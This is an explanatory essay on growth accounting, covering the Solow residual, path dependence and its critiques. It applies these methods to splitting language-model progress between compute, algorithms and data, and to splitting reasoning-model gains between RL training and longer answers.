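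The residual, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called "a measure of our ignorance", also depends on which inputs the accountant counts. If workers become better educated but the accounts include only their hours, the effect of schooling goes into the residual. Hulten reports a study of American business between 1995 and 2003 in which the residual accounted for about half of the growth in output per hour. When the researchers counted spending on research, brands and organisation as investment, its share fell to 35%.

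### Small changes and long periods

Even if all these assumptions hold, capital and technology multiply each other's effects, but this interaction adds very little to growth in a single year. If inputs alone would raise output by 1% and technology alone would raise it by 1%, together they multiply output by 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201, so the interaction contributes only 0.01 of the 2.01 percentage points of growth. For smaller changes the interaction's share is even smaller, and in the equation for growth rates it is zero.

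The interaction between inputs and technology reappears when the changes accumulate over many years. After 70 years of 1% annual growth from each, inputs alone would have doubled output, as would technology alone, but together they have quadrupled it. The gain is three times the original output, and a third of it required both causes. Annual accounts don't show this interaction because each year's 1% is measured against output that both causes have already raised.

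Solow's figures show the effect. His calculation adds capital first, at the technology of 1909. One could equally well add technology first, multiplying the starting output of $0.623 per hour by 1.809 to get $1.127, the output with the new technology and the old capital, and then add the capital.

| Order | Capital's part | Technology's part |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, then technology | 8 cents (13%) | 57 cents (87%) |
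| Technology, then capital | 15 cents (23%) | 50 cents (77%) |

Adding up the annual growth rates amounts to using logarithms, and gives capital 17% of the credit and technology 83%. Technology gets most of the credit in every version, so Solow's main finding doesn't depend on the order, although the exact figure of seven eighths does.

### Paths that give different totals

Taking logarithms removes the interaction from Solow's production function, as it did when fertiliser doubled a crop's yield and water tripled it. Other production functions still have an interaction after taking logarithms. The contributions of inputs and technology, each summed over time, can then depend on the path the economy took, even if every step was too small to show an interaction.

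Suppose a worker and K machines do the same job side by side. Each machine makes 1 unit a day and the worker makes a units, so daily output is K + a. At first there is one machine and a = 1. Later there are three machines, and better tools have raised a to 3, so output has gone from 2 to 6 units. Throughout, the worker receives the units they make, and the machines' owner receives the rest.

If the machines arrive first, capital doubles output from 2 to 4, and technology then raises it by half, from 4 to 6. If the tools arrive first, technology accounts for the doubling and capital for the increase by half. In natural logarithms, total growth is log 6 − log 2 = 1.10.

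| Path | Capital's contribution | Technology's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, then tools | 0.69 (63%) | 0.41 (37%) |
| Tools, then machines | 0.41 (37%) | 0.69 (63%) |

The difference comes from the weights. If the machines arrive first, capital's share of income rises from a half to three quarters as the number of machines triples. If the tools arrive first, capital's share falls to a quarter and then climbs back to a half as the machines arrive, so the same tripling of capital gets a smaller weight. An accountant with data for only the beginning and the end would normally average the two income shares, both a half, and credit capital with 50% of the growth. But the causes are additive when measured in units of output, since each adds 2 units a day in either order.

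The continuous version of the residual is a Divisia index, which adds up growth rates using weights that change along the way. In 1973, Hulten worked out the general condition for such an index to depend only on the start and end points, not on the path between them. This holds if the weights come from the slopes of a single underlying function, which Hulten calls a potential function, and if that function also meets a condition on returns to scale. Solow's production function, with constant returns and competitive prices, meets these requirements, but the workshop's doesn't because its technology improves only the worker.

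Hulten notes that if the accountant knows technology works only by making labour more effective, dividing the residual by labour's income share at every moment makes the result independent of the path. In the workshop, the corrected index shows that a has tripled on either path. If technology improves capital and labour at different rates, the residual is independent of the path only for a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which income shares never change. Otherwise, Hulten writes, economists must use more complex statistical methods or accept that their answer may not be unique. Even when the residual and the combined contribution of the inputs don't depend on the path, the division of that contribution between capital and labour can still depend on which grew first.

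### Nelson's objection

Nelson (1973), in *Recent Exercises in Growth Accounting*, argued that economists can't credit each input separately when inputs complement each other, because growth in one raises the effect of the others.

As an extreme example, a haulage company with 10 lorries and 10 drivers, one to a lorry, expands to 20 of each and makes twice as many deliveries. If 30% of its income goes to the owners of the lorries and 70% to the drivers, growth accounting credits the lorries with 30% of the growth. But adding only the lorries or only the drivers would have produced no extra deliveries. The 30% is not the marginal effect of lorries either, since adding one to the original fleet has no effect and removing one loses a tenth of the deliveries. The figure depends on what drivers can earn. If a shortage of drivers had raised their share of income to 80%, the lorries would have received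 20% of the credit for the same expansion.

Most firms can replace some workers with machines, so marginal effects usually exist, but they change as other inputs grow. Nelson also doubted growth accounting's assumptions about the economy. According to *Technology and Growth*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of his essays, he sees an economy in constant disequilibrium, where growth comes from interactions among many public and private organisations. There is less reason to expect prices to match marginal effects in such an economy.

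Growth accountants can accept that inputs work together. The marginal effect of capital depends on the labour and technology already in place, so each year's weight reflects how complementary the three are that year. Barro describes growth accounting as a preliminary step, before economists ask how policies, saving and other underlying conditions affect inputs and technology. Hulten likewise sees the accounts as a complement to detailed studies of particular inventions, and thinks no model of a whole economy could capture how innovation happens.

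This answers Nelson for small changes. Capital's share of income may be a good estimate of the percentage by which output would grow if a country had 1% more capital next year. But it doesn't justify claiming that a given percentage of forty years' growth "came from" capital, because removing forty years of investment is not a small change. Barro adds that growth accounting is particularly useful when the conditions that determine the growth of inputs are largely independent of those that determine technical change. They often aren't, because better technology gives people a reason to invest and more income to invest.

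### Capital that technology calls forth

Suppose that capital receives a third of income, that the number of workers is constant and that people save a fixed fraction of what they earn. An invention raises output by 1%. Saving therefore rises by 1%, and over time this increases the capital stock by 1%, which adds a third of 1% to output. People save part of that too, so capital grows by another third of 1% and adds a ninth of 1% to output. The series continues, and the total effect of the invention is

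1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5%.

If inventions raise productivity by 1% every year, the economy approaches a steady state in which output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 1.5% a year. Growth accounting attributes a third of this output growth, or 0.5 points, to capital and the remaining 1 point to technology. Yet without technical progress, output per worker would eventually stop growing. Each addition to capital per worker would raise output by less than the one before, until saving was only enough to replace worn-out machines.

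If instead inventions continued but capital per worker stayed the same, output per worker would grow by 1% a year. Stopping technical progress would therefore reduce long-run growth by 1.5 points, and stopping accumulation would reduce it by 0.5. These losses add up to 2 points, although total growth is only 1.5 points. The residual of 1 point correctly measures technology's effect when capital per worker is held constant. It understates how much long-run growth would fall if invention stopped, because part of technology's effect passes through capital, a mediator.

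Hulten accepts that one could plausibly count this induced accumulation as an effect of technology. He describes an alternative, the Harrodian residual, which divides the ordinary residual by labour's share of income. If y is output per worker, the growth equation becomes

gy = gA / (1 − sK) + [sK / (1 − sK)] × gK/Q,

where gK/Q is the growth rate of the ratio of capital to output. Capital now gets credit only if it grows faster than output. In the steady state it doesn't, so technology gets 1/(2/3) = 1.5 points, the whole of the growth. The method doesn't always favour technology so heavily. The table compares the steady state with an invented economy that invests much more.

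| | Steady state | Rapid investment |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per worker | 1.5% | 3% |
| Growth of capital per worker | 1.5% | 6% |
| Solow residual | 1 point | 1 point |
| Capital's share of growth, Solow's method | 33% | 67% |
| Capital's share of growth, Harrodian method | 0% | 50% |

Both methods use the same data and production function, but they make different assumptions about what would have happened to capital without technical progress. Solow's method holds capital per worker at its actual level, while the Harrodian method holds the ratio of capital to output at its actual level. The Harrodian assumption is closer to how people save in the simple model, but only in the long run. Just after an invention raises output by 1%, capital hasn't responded, so the Harrodian method credits technology with 1.5 points and capital with −0.5. As capital catches up in later years, the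 method reverses the −0.5 by crediting capital with 0.5 points of growth, although the invention caused that growth too.

Barro finds a similar split in a model where technical progress consists of inventing new kinds of intermediate inputs, such as components. If the number of kinds grows by 1.5% a year and these inputs receive a third of income, output per worker also grows by 1.5%. The residual contains 1 percentage point of this growth. The other 0.5 appears as growth in the quantity of inputs, because firms buy the new kinds as well as the old. Barro doesn't propose changing the weights. He considers the residual a correct measure of the part it covers, and uses theory afterwards to explain why inputs grew.

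Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, argue for using theory earlier in the accounting. They stress that many inventions have no effect until someone buys the equipment that contains them, so this kind of progress requires investment. Standard accounts also treat old and new machines as alike. In these accounts, US productivity growth slows sharply around 1973, which would mean that technology was almost dormant during the years that brought personal computers and mobile phones. Greenwood and Jovanovic instead measure progress in making equipment by the fall in its price relative to consumer goods, which averaged about 4% a year after the Second World War and showed no such slowdown. This separates technology from investment better than a single residual does, though it can't show what new designs would have achieved if nobody had bought the machines.

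Capital accumulation can also cause technical progress. In the model in *Capital Accumulation and Innovation as Complementary Factors in Long-Run Growth* (Howitt and Aghion, 1998), research needs capital as well as people, so the rate of technical change depends on capital per effective worker. An investment subsidy therefore permanently raises the growth rate, which it couldn't do in the simple model. If Howitt and Aghion are right, the Harrodian method attributes too much growth to technology, because accumulation caused some of the technical progress.

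The three treatments lead to different advice. Someone asking what growth would have been without inventions should count the capital that inventions induced as part of their contribution. Hulten's alternative comes closer to this than the ordinary residual does. A government deciding whether to subsidise investment needs to know whether capital speeds up research. Neither set of shares shows this, so the government would have to test Howitt and Aghion's assumption directly.

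### The accounting-identity critique

The economists Jesus Felipe and John McCombie have a more basic objection, which Henry Phelps Brown, Herbert Simon and Paul Samuelson had raised in earlier forms. They deny that the residual is evidence about technology at all. National accountants define total income so that it equals the value of output. If w is the average wage and r is the average return on a unit of capital, both adjusted for inflation, then

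Q = wL + rK.

This is true by definition, whether or not firms compete and whether or not the economy has a production function. Turning it into growth rates and rearranging gives

gQ − sK gK − sL gL = sL gw + sK gr.

The left-hand side is the Solow residual. The right-hand side is the growth of wages and of the return on capital, each weighted by its share of income. If wages rise by 1.5% a year, the return on capital is constant, and labour receives two thirds of income, then the residual has to be 1% a year, whatever happened to technology.

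For example, suppose that 50 farm workers each produce and earn 1 unit, and 50 factory workers each produce and earn 2. If ten farm workers move to the factories, output rises from 150 to 160, while the number of workers stays at 100. If we ignore capital and count all workers alike, the residual is 6.7%, even though technology has not changed. Barro notes that such shifts appear as input growth if the accountant weights farm and factory workers separately by their incomes.

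Felipe and McCombie also criticise attempts to confirm production functions statistically. If income shares are nearly constant, the identity has almost the same form as a Cobb–Douglas function, so the function can fit the data well even if it describes no real technology. In 1974 Anwar Shaikh demonstrated this by applying Solow's method to data from an invented economy, which spelled the word HUMBUG when plotted, and getting an almost perfect fit. An engineer could test a production function for a single steelworks by counting tonnes of steel. But a whole country's output and capital are sums of money corrected for inflation, and Felipe and McCombie argue that there are no separate physical quantities to test the function against.

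Solow replied to Shaikh that his own method assumes that there is a production function and that capital and labour earn their marginal products. It shows how to interpret the data given those assumptions, and was never a test of them. This is a fair account of the method, but it means that neither a plausible residual nor a close fit can support the assumptions. The evidence that income shares measure marginal effects has to come from elsewhere.

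Growth accountants still find the residual useful as a description. Hulten (2000), in *Total Factor Productivity*, defends it as a simple and consistent way to organise data on growth, despite its flaws. It can also help to reveal errors in the data. If output equals total income, the residual can be calculated either from quantities of capital and labour or from wages and returns, and the two results must agree. Barro recounts how Chang-Tai Hsieh tried both methods for Singapore. The residual was close to zero using quantities but 2.2% a year using wages and returns, so some of the data had to be wrong. The official figures showed so much new capital that the return on it should have fallen steeply, but returns in financial markets had been fairly stable. Hsieh concluded that the official statistics greatly overstated the growth of capital.

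Descriptions can also narrow a search for causes. Hulten cites a comparison in which output per hour grew by 3% a year in the United States and 1.5% in 15 European Union countries between 1995 and 2005. The residual made up about half of American growth and a fifth of European growth, or roughly 1.5 and 0.3 points. Most of the gap was therefore in the residual, so an economist trying to explain the gap would look there before looking at Europe's slower accumulation of capital. The reason might be technology, management, or an input that the accountants had failed to count. In his Nobel lecture, Solow said he would be happy if people accepted that such results point to "a qualitative truth and give perhaps some guide to orders of magnitude".

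## Dividing language-model progress between computing power and algorithms

Developers train language models with far more computing power than they did ten years ago, and they have also found better algorithms for using it. Computing power, or compute, is fairly easy to estimate as the number of arithmetic operations in a training run (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Nobody can measure the quality of the algorithms directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the improvement that the extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual.

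### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers use scaling laws in place of income shares. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to data on how performance improves with compute. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token of a text. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without it.

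Suppose an old method reaches a loss of 3.0 with 10^20 FLOP, and a new method reaches it with 2 × 10^19, a fivefold gain. At the same gain, using 10^20 FLOP on the new method gives the same loss as using 5 × 10^20 on the old one, so researchers say a developer who does the former has an "effective compute" of 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

This comparison gives the gain at one level of performance. Researchers usually assume that a method multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, so a fivefold gain in a small experiment would also be fivefold in the largest training run. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the new method then shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. Economists would call such progress Hicks-neutral. This assumption makes the accounting easy, because effective compute is the gain times the compute, and taking logarithms removes the interaction.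 If compute grows 100-fold and algorithms give a fivefold gain, effective compute grows 500-fold, and the algorithms' share is log 5 / log 500, or 26%, whichever factor is counted first.

### The estimate from historical models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their results on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They started from a scaling law for a model with N parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on D tokens:

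L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, E is the part that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication, Y:

N_eff = N × exp[α′(Y − Y0)] and D_eff = D × exp[β′(Y − Y0)].

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In the paper's preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

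Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this kind of algorithmic progress is equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of that growth and algorithms for 42%.

Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for the improvement between pairs of models, averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be changed. This time they measured the improvement in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. In the table, "compute" combines the parts for model size and data size, and "algorithms" combines the parts for using each more efficiently. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that process a text one token at a time. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in the GPT models, replaced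 them.

| Improvement | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 (2021) | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

"Algorithmic progress in language models" attributes 60–95% of performance gains to compute and 5–40% to algorithms. The shares vary partly because compute grew faster in later years. They also depend on the scale used to measure progress, because two factors that each multiply effective compute still interact in their effect on perplexity.

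Ho and colleagues were cautious about the figure of 22,000, because they had never observed a gain that large between two models and some methods might work only at large scales. They had also tried versions of the scaling law in which the exponents α and β change over time, so that the lines on the graph become steeper. These versions fitted the data almost as well as the preferred one, so the historical record was compatible with a constant factor but gave little reason to believe in one.

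### Looking for the missing gains

If algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to find the inventions responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one component of a system to see how much worse it gets. In a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function (part of each layer's arithmetic) improved efficiency by 17%, and a newer way of representing word positions improved it by 44%. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. The combined gain from everything they tested was less than 10×. From other publications, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested contributed a further factor of less than 10, for a total under 100×.

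Multiplying even these gains together overstated their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four components one at a time, the separate losses of efficiency implied a combined gain of about 3.5×, but reversing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. Ablation measures each component's effect when added last, to a system whose other components are suited to working with it. The farmer overcounted in the same way by removing fertiliser and water separately from a field that had both.

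Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the part of the loss above an unavoidable 1.9 by about 14% for the LSTM and about 19% for the modern transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An older version of the transformer improved with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one, which suggests that the later refinements they tested help by about the same factor at every size.

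The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers depends on the amount of compute, so Gundlach and colleagues describe it with a function, f(C), rather than a single number. The old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f(C). At around 10^15 FLOP, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9×. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a large training run in 2023, they find a gain of 352× from switching to even an early transformer. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at about 7×, using a formula in which the transformer lowers the avoidable loss by the same proportion at every scale.

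The other scale-dependent change came in 2022, when researchers corrected the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. This "Chinchilla" rule, named after the model introduced with it, gives a further 3.7× gain at the 2023 scale. The remaining innovations contribute another 2.6×, and all the gains multiplied together come to about 3,360×. Measured in logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the combined gain.

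The total is very uncertain. The experiments stopped below 10^18 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the lines by more than four orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to 25%, with the lines held in place at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. Better-tuned LSTMs might also scale better. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried.

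Experiments by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab also found modest gains at small scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, describes how the team added methods to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the original. Three methods that developers use at every model size gave a combined gain of 3.5×. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave almost no training gain. Josephson contrasts these results with gains of 10–50× or more for methods that depend on large amounts of compute, chiefly the transformer. Those larger figures come from other publications, and the team tested only one size of model, so the experiments are better evidence for the modest gains at small scale than for the larger gains from compute-dependent methods.

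### A gain that grows with compute

Computing power and algorithms interact when a method's gain depends on compute. Suppose a new method gives a 10-fold gain in a small training run and a 1,000-fold gain in a run a million times larger. The table shows effective compute, the amount the old method would need to get the same result.

| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| **Old method** | 1 | 1,000,000 |
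| **New method** | 10 | 1,000,000,000 |

In powers of ten, the four outcomes are 0, 6, 1 and 9, so the interaction is 9 − 1 − 6 + 0 = 2, and taking logarithms no longer removes it. The method gets credit for 1 of the 9 powers of ten (11%) if we introduce it before increasing the compute, and 3 of the 9 (33%) if we introduce it afterwards. With a constant gain of 10, it would get 1 of 7 (14%) in either order.

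An "algorithm share" therefore needs a reference scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how much the choice of scale matters, using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold (doubling about every 7 months) if compute grows as it actually did, but only 155-fold (doubling about every 13 months) if compute is held at 10^18 FLOP.

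The rate also depends on which old method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, all with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Compared with ordinary transformers, it is always 2×, so the rate of progress is zero. Nobody in this example has invented anything after the first year. (The zero may be too low, since Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixtures of experts also grows with compute.)

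*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, concludes that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind, in which a single switch to transformers shows up as years of steady progress. A commenter objects that Ho and colleagues had models of many sizes from different years, so the fit should in principle have shown no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. The objection is fair, but the commenter adds that compute and time rise together in the data, which makes the results very noisy. Since changing exponents fitted almost as well as constant ones, I doubt that the historical data can show whether the halving time is mostly an artefact.

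### Better data in the residual

Like Solow's residual, the progress left over after accounting for compute includes inputs that nobody counted separately. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge argues that the name "algorithmic progress" is misleading because much of this remainder comes from better training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this using one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on the full grid of combinations, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data gave a gain of 12× and newer recipes 3.7×. An additive model explained 88% of the variance in test scores across the grid, so Patel and Han conclude that data and recipes hardly interact.

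That conclusion holds better for test scores than for compute. If the two gains multiplied, changing both would give a gain of about 44× over the six years, but the joint gain was roughly 15×, or 1.57× a year. The experiment also can't show how the split changes at larger scales. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for big models, and that newer recipes mainly helped by making very large training runs possible.

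### Is there still a useful overall rate?

Anson Ho accepted much of the criticism in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, writing that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading about where the gains came from. He also accepted Parker Whitfill's objection to the 2024 model's assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests that the assumption is badly wrong. It finds that shared algorithmic progress improved efficiency by 7.5×, while the compute needed for a given capability differed by up to 61× between developers.

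Ho still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. Estimates from different methods are all consistent with rapid progress. In one direct comparison, the open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2–5× a year. More compute can't explain this improvement, though better data could. Ho also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute.

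The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several estimates, partly because the compute needed for training and the price of running models (after allowing for cheaper hardware) both fall roughly threefold a year. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. If so, the two rates have different causes and agree by coincidence.

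Estimates in current use still vary widely.

| Source | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated to the largest runs |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | A 2024 study |
| Epoch AI | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | Ho's best guess for all training, including RL |
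| *The Closing Window* | 3–60× | Range of published estimates |

Some of the spread comes from what each estimate covers, since RL training and better data raise the rate and small models lower it.

An overall rate can still help someone who expects compute to keep growing as it has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth rates for hardware, investment and algorithms to estimate that effective compute rises about tenfold a year. If the algorithmic rate includes gains from scaling up, the combined rate can be correct for the past but would be too high if compute stopped growing.

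Governments that want to limit dangerous models by capping training compute need to know how fast compute requirements will fall. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that falling requirements would force governments to keep lowering the cap, until developers could train dangerous models on small, unmonitored computers. Forethought replies that if most gains depend on scale, a fixed cap would hold for longer than the usual rates imply. Even the 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP came almost entirely from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which developers can do only once.

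## Estimates from released models: RL training or longer reasoning

OpenAI's o1 (September 2024), the first reasoning model, did far better on mathematics and science tests than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, although it probably took less than 20% more compute to train. Most of the gain must have come from something other than a larger training run. Outsiders can't vary RL training and reasoning length separately in a company's models, so they compare its released models at the reasoning lengths those models produce.

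### Two splits of nearly the same data

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI made such a comparison in August 2025, treating reasoning as one more algorithmic innovation. To estimate its compute-equivalent gain, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for one company's models. They used the curve to find the compute that normally matches a reasoning model's score, then divided it by the compute of the older model used for comparison. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1 had a gain of roughly 9× over GPT-4o.

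To separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning, Ho and Berg used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), which can answer with "extended thinking" on or off. The model is the same in both settings, so training can't explain the difference between them. Ho and Berg compared each setting with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With thinking on, the gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. With thinking off, the gain was about half as large on a logarithmic scale, which would be about 3.2× for the central estimate. Turning thinking on would then multiply that by another 3.2×. Ho and Berg credited the gain with thinking off to training and the additional gain to longer reasoning, so the two contributed roughly equally.

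On 3 October 2025, Ord published a different analysis of the same test results. He plotted accuracy against the number of tokens on a logarithmic axis and drew a straight line through the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls slightly below this line. Ord calls the vertical gap the RL boost, because it compares the two models at the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer answers.

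| Test | RL boost (points) | Boost from length (points) | Length's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

MATH level 5 consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition exam. On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

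In the notation of the four-cell table, Ord's RL boost is Y10 − Y00, the effect of RL training when added first. Ord credits length with Y11 − Y10, its effect when added last. Y10 is an estimate, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more than its predecessor even with thinking off, so Ord had to extend the line to shorter answers. Adding length first would require the older model's score at 30 times its usual length, which these data don't include.

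### Extra tokens and different scales

With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning thinking on multiplied the number by a further 10–20. Ho and Berg cite these figures as a reason for caution but still credit all of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off to training, while Ord credits part of it to longer outputs.

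On MATH, Ord's line rises by 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in length, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase, so tripling the length adds 9 points. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off lies on the line and writes three times as much as its predecessor, it scores 15 points higher, 6 from the RL boost and 9 from length. Training would then account for all 15 points, or 44% of the total gain of 34, under Ho and Berg's rule, but only the 6, or 18%, under Ord's.

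The two analyses also use different scales. Ho and Berg divide the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain, while Ord divides percentage points. The "roughly even" split depends on using the logarithm. In plain multiples of compute, the first step, training, goes from 1 to 3.2 and the second from 3.2 to 10, so training would get only 24% of the credit.

If Ho and Berg's S-shaped curve is the usual logistic one and the older model lies on it, compute-equivalent gain rises with the log-odds of a correct answer. The steepness of the curve cancels out when we divide one logarithm by another, so their method would divide the improvement in log-odds. Ho and Berg worry that they may have underestimated the gains by ignoring progress in pretraining algorithms. Under these assumptions, that error would change the size of both gains but not the split between them.

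It is possible to see roughly how much each difference matters. The table below uses Ord's gains with invented starting scores of 50% on MATH and 5% on the mock AIME. It again assumes that the model with thinking off lies on Ord's line and writes three times as much as its predecessor. (On the mock AIME, the line rises by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in length.)

| What counts as training | Scale | Training's share, MATH | Training's share, mock AIME |
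|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at equal length (Ord) | Points | 18% | 8% |
| Gap at equal length | Log-odds | 15% | 20% |
| Whole step with thinking off | Points | 44% | 37% |
| Whole step with thinking off (Ho and Berg) | Log-odds | 37% | 56% |

In this example, most of the disagreement comes from the extra tokens. The scale matters less. Log-odds stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, so they give more credit to RL on the mock AIME, where the RL boost comes at the bottom of the range, and more to length on MATH, where longer reasoning takes the model towards the top.

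Ord's treatment of the extra tokens is better for comparing what two models can do for the same money, since a company pays for three times as many tokens whether or not they are called thinking. Ho and Berg's treatment suits a customer who wants to know what the newer model adds with thinking off, but training's share then depends on how much Anthropic has the model write in that mode. If the model with thinking off had written ten times as much as its predecessor, it would have been 25 points better on MATH according to Ord's line. Training's share, measured in points, would have risen from 44% to 74%, even though the trained model's accuracy at each length would have been the same.

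### The share depends on the range

Ord's own share also changes if we consider a different range of lengths. On his straight line for MATH, an answer k times as long as the older model's gains 6 points from RL training and about 19 × log k from length, using logarithms to base 10. Length's share is therefore

19 log k / (6 + 19 log k).

| Increase in length | RL boost (points) | Boost from length (points) | Length's share |
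|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 | 6 | 49% |
| 3× | 6 | 9 | 60% |
| 10× | 6 | 19 | 76% |
| 30× | 6 | 28 | 82% |

Every row describes the same trained model. A company that limited answers to twice the old length would find that RL training and length contributed about equally to the gain, while one that let answers grow thirtyfold would find that length contributed most of it. Ord reasonably uses the full range because the highest scores required it, but the 82% figure depends on how people used the model as well as on what training did to it.

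The formula can't hold for every length, because no model can score more than 100%. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the straight lines on such graphs are the middle of S-shaped curves, which flatten at both ends. This matters most on the mock AIME, where scores start close to zero. As answers get shorter, an S-curve levels off above zero instead of continuing to fall like a straight line, so it would predict a higher score for the trained model at short lengths and a larger RL boost. Ord acknowledges that part of the extreme 92% comes from using a straight line, but reports that the RL boost remains substantially smaller than the boost from length with any S-curve.

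Ord notes that RL training taught the model to make productive use of much longer reasoning. Length is therefore a mediator of RL training's effect, as capital is of an invention's effect when the invention makes people invest more. An estimate of what the model would have lost without RL training should include whatever part of the 28 points depended on learning to use long answers. Ord's split instead measures how much of the gain a user has to pay for again with every question, which is what he needs for his argument about costs.

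The slope of the line doesn't show how much the model had to learn. Forethought notes that brute force also produces a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so the shape alone can't distinguish o1's reasoning from brute force. Forethought guesses that o1 did better, since otherwise OpenAI would probably not have taken so long to develop it, but the published charts provide little evidence on the question.

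### One uncertain pair of models

Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Ho and Berg consider the assumption plausible because Anthropic described the newer model, with thinking off, as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". But an upgrade could also include better pretraining or other changes.

Ord argues that such changes would only strengthen his conclusion, because some of the gap he attributes to RL would have come from them instead. He is right about improvements that raised the model's score at a given length. But if Anthropic had already given the October 2024 model some RL training of the same kind, the comparison would understate RL's contribution.

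Other companies' models don't provide a cleaner test. Ho and Berg think OpenAI may have built o3 (April 2025) on GPT-4.1 (April 2025) rather than on GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) is the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), but DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the output of an earlier version of R1, which it had built on V2.5 (2024). V3 is therefore a flawed baseline, because it already contained some of the effects of reasoning training. Ho and Berg also lacked compute estimates for Google's Gemini models and had too few results to fit curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok.

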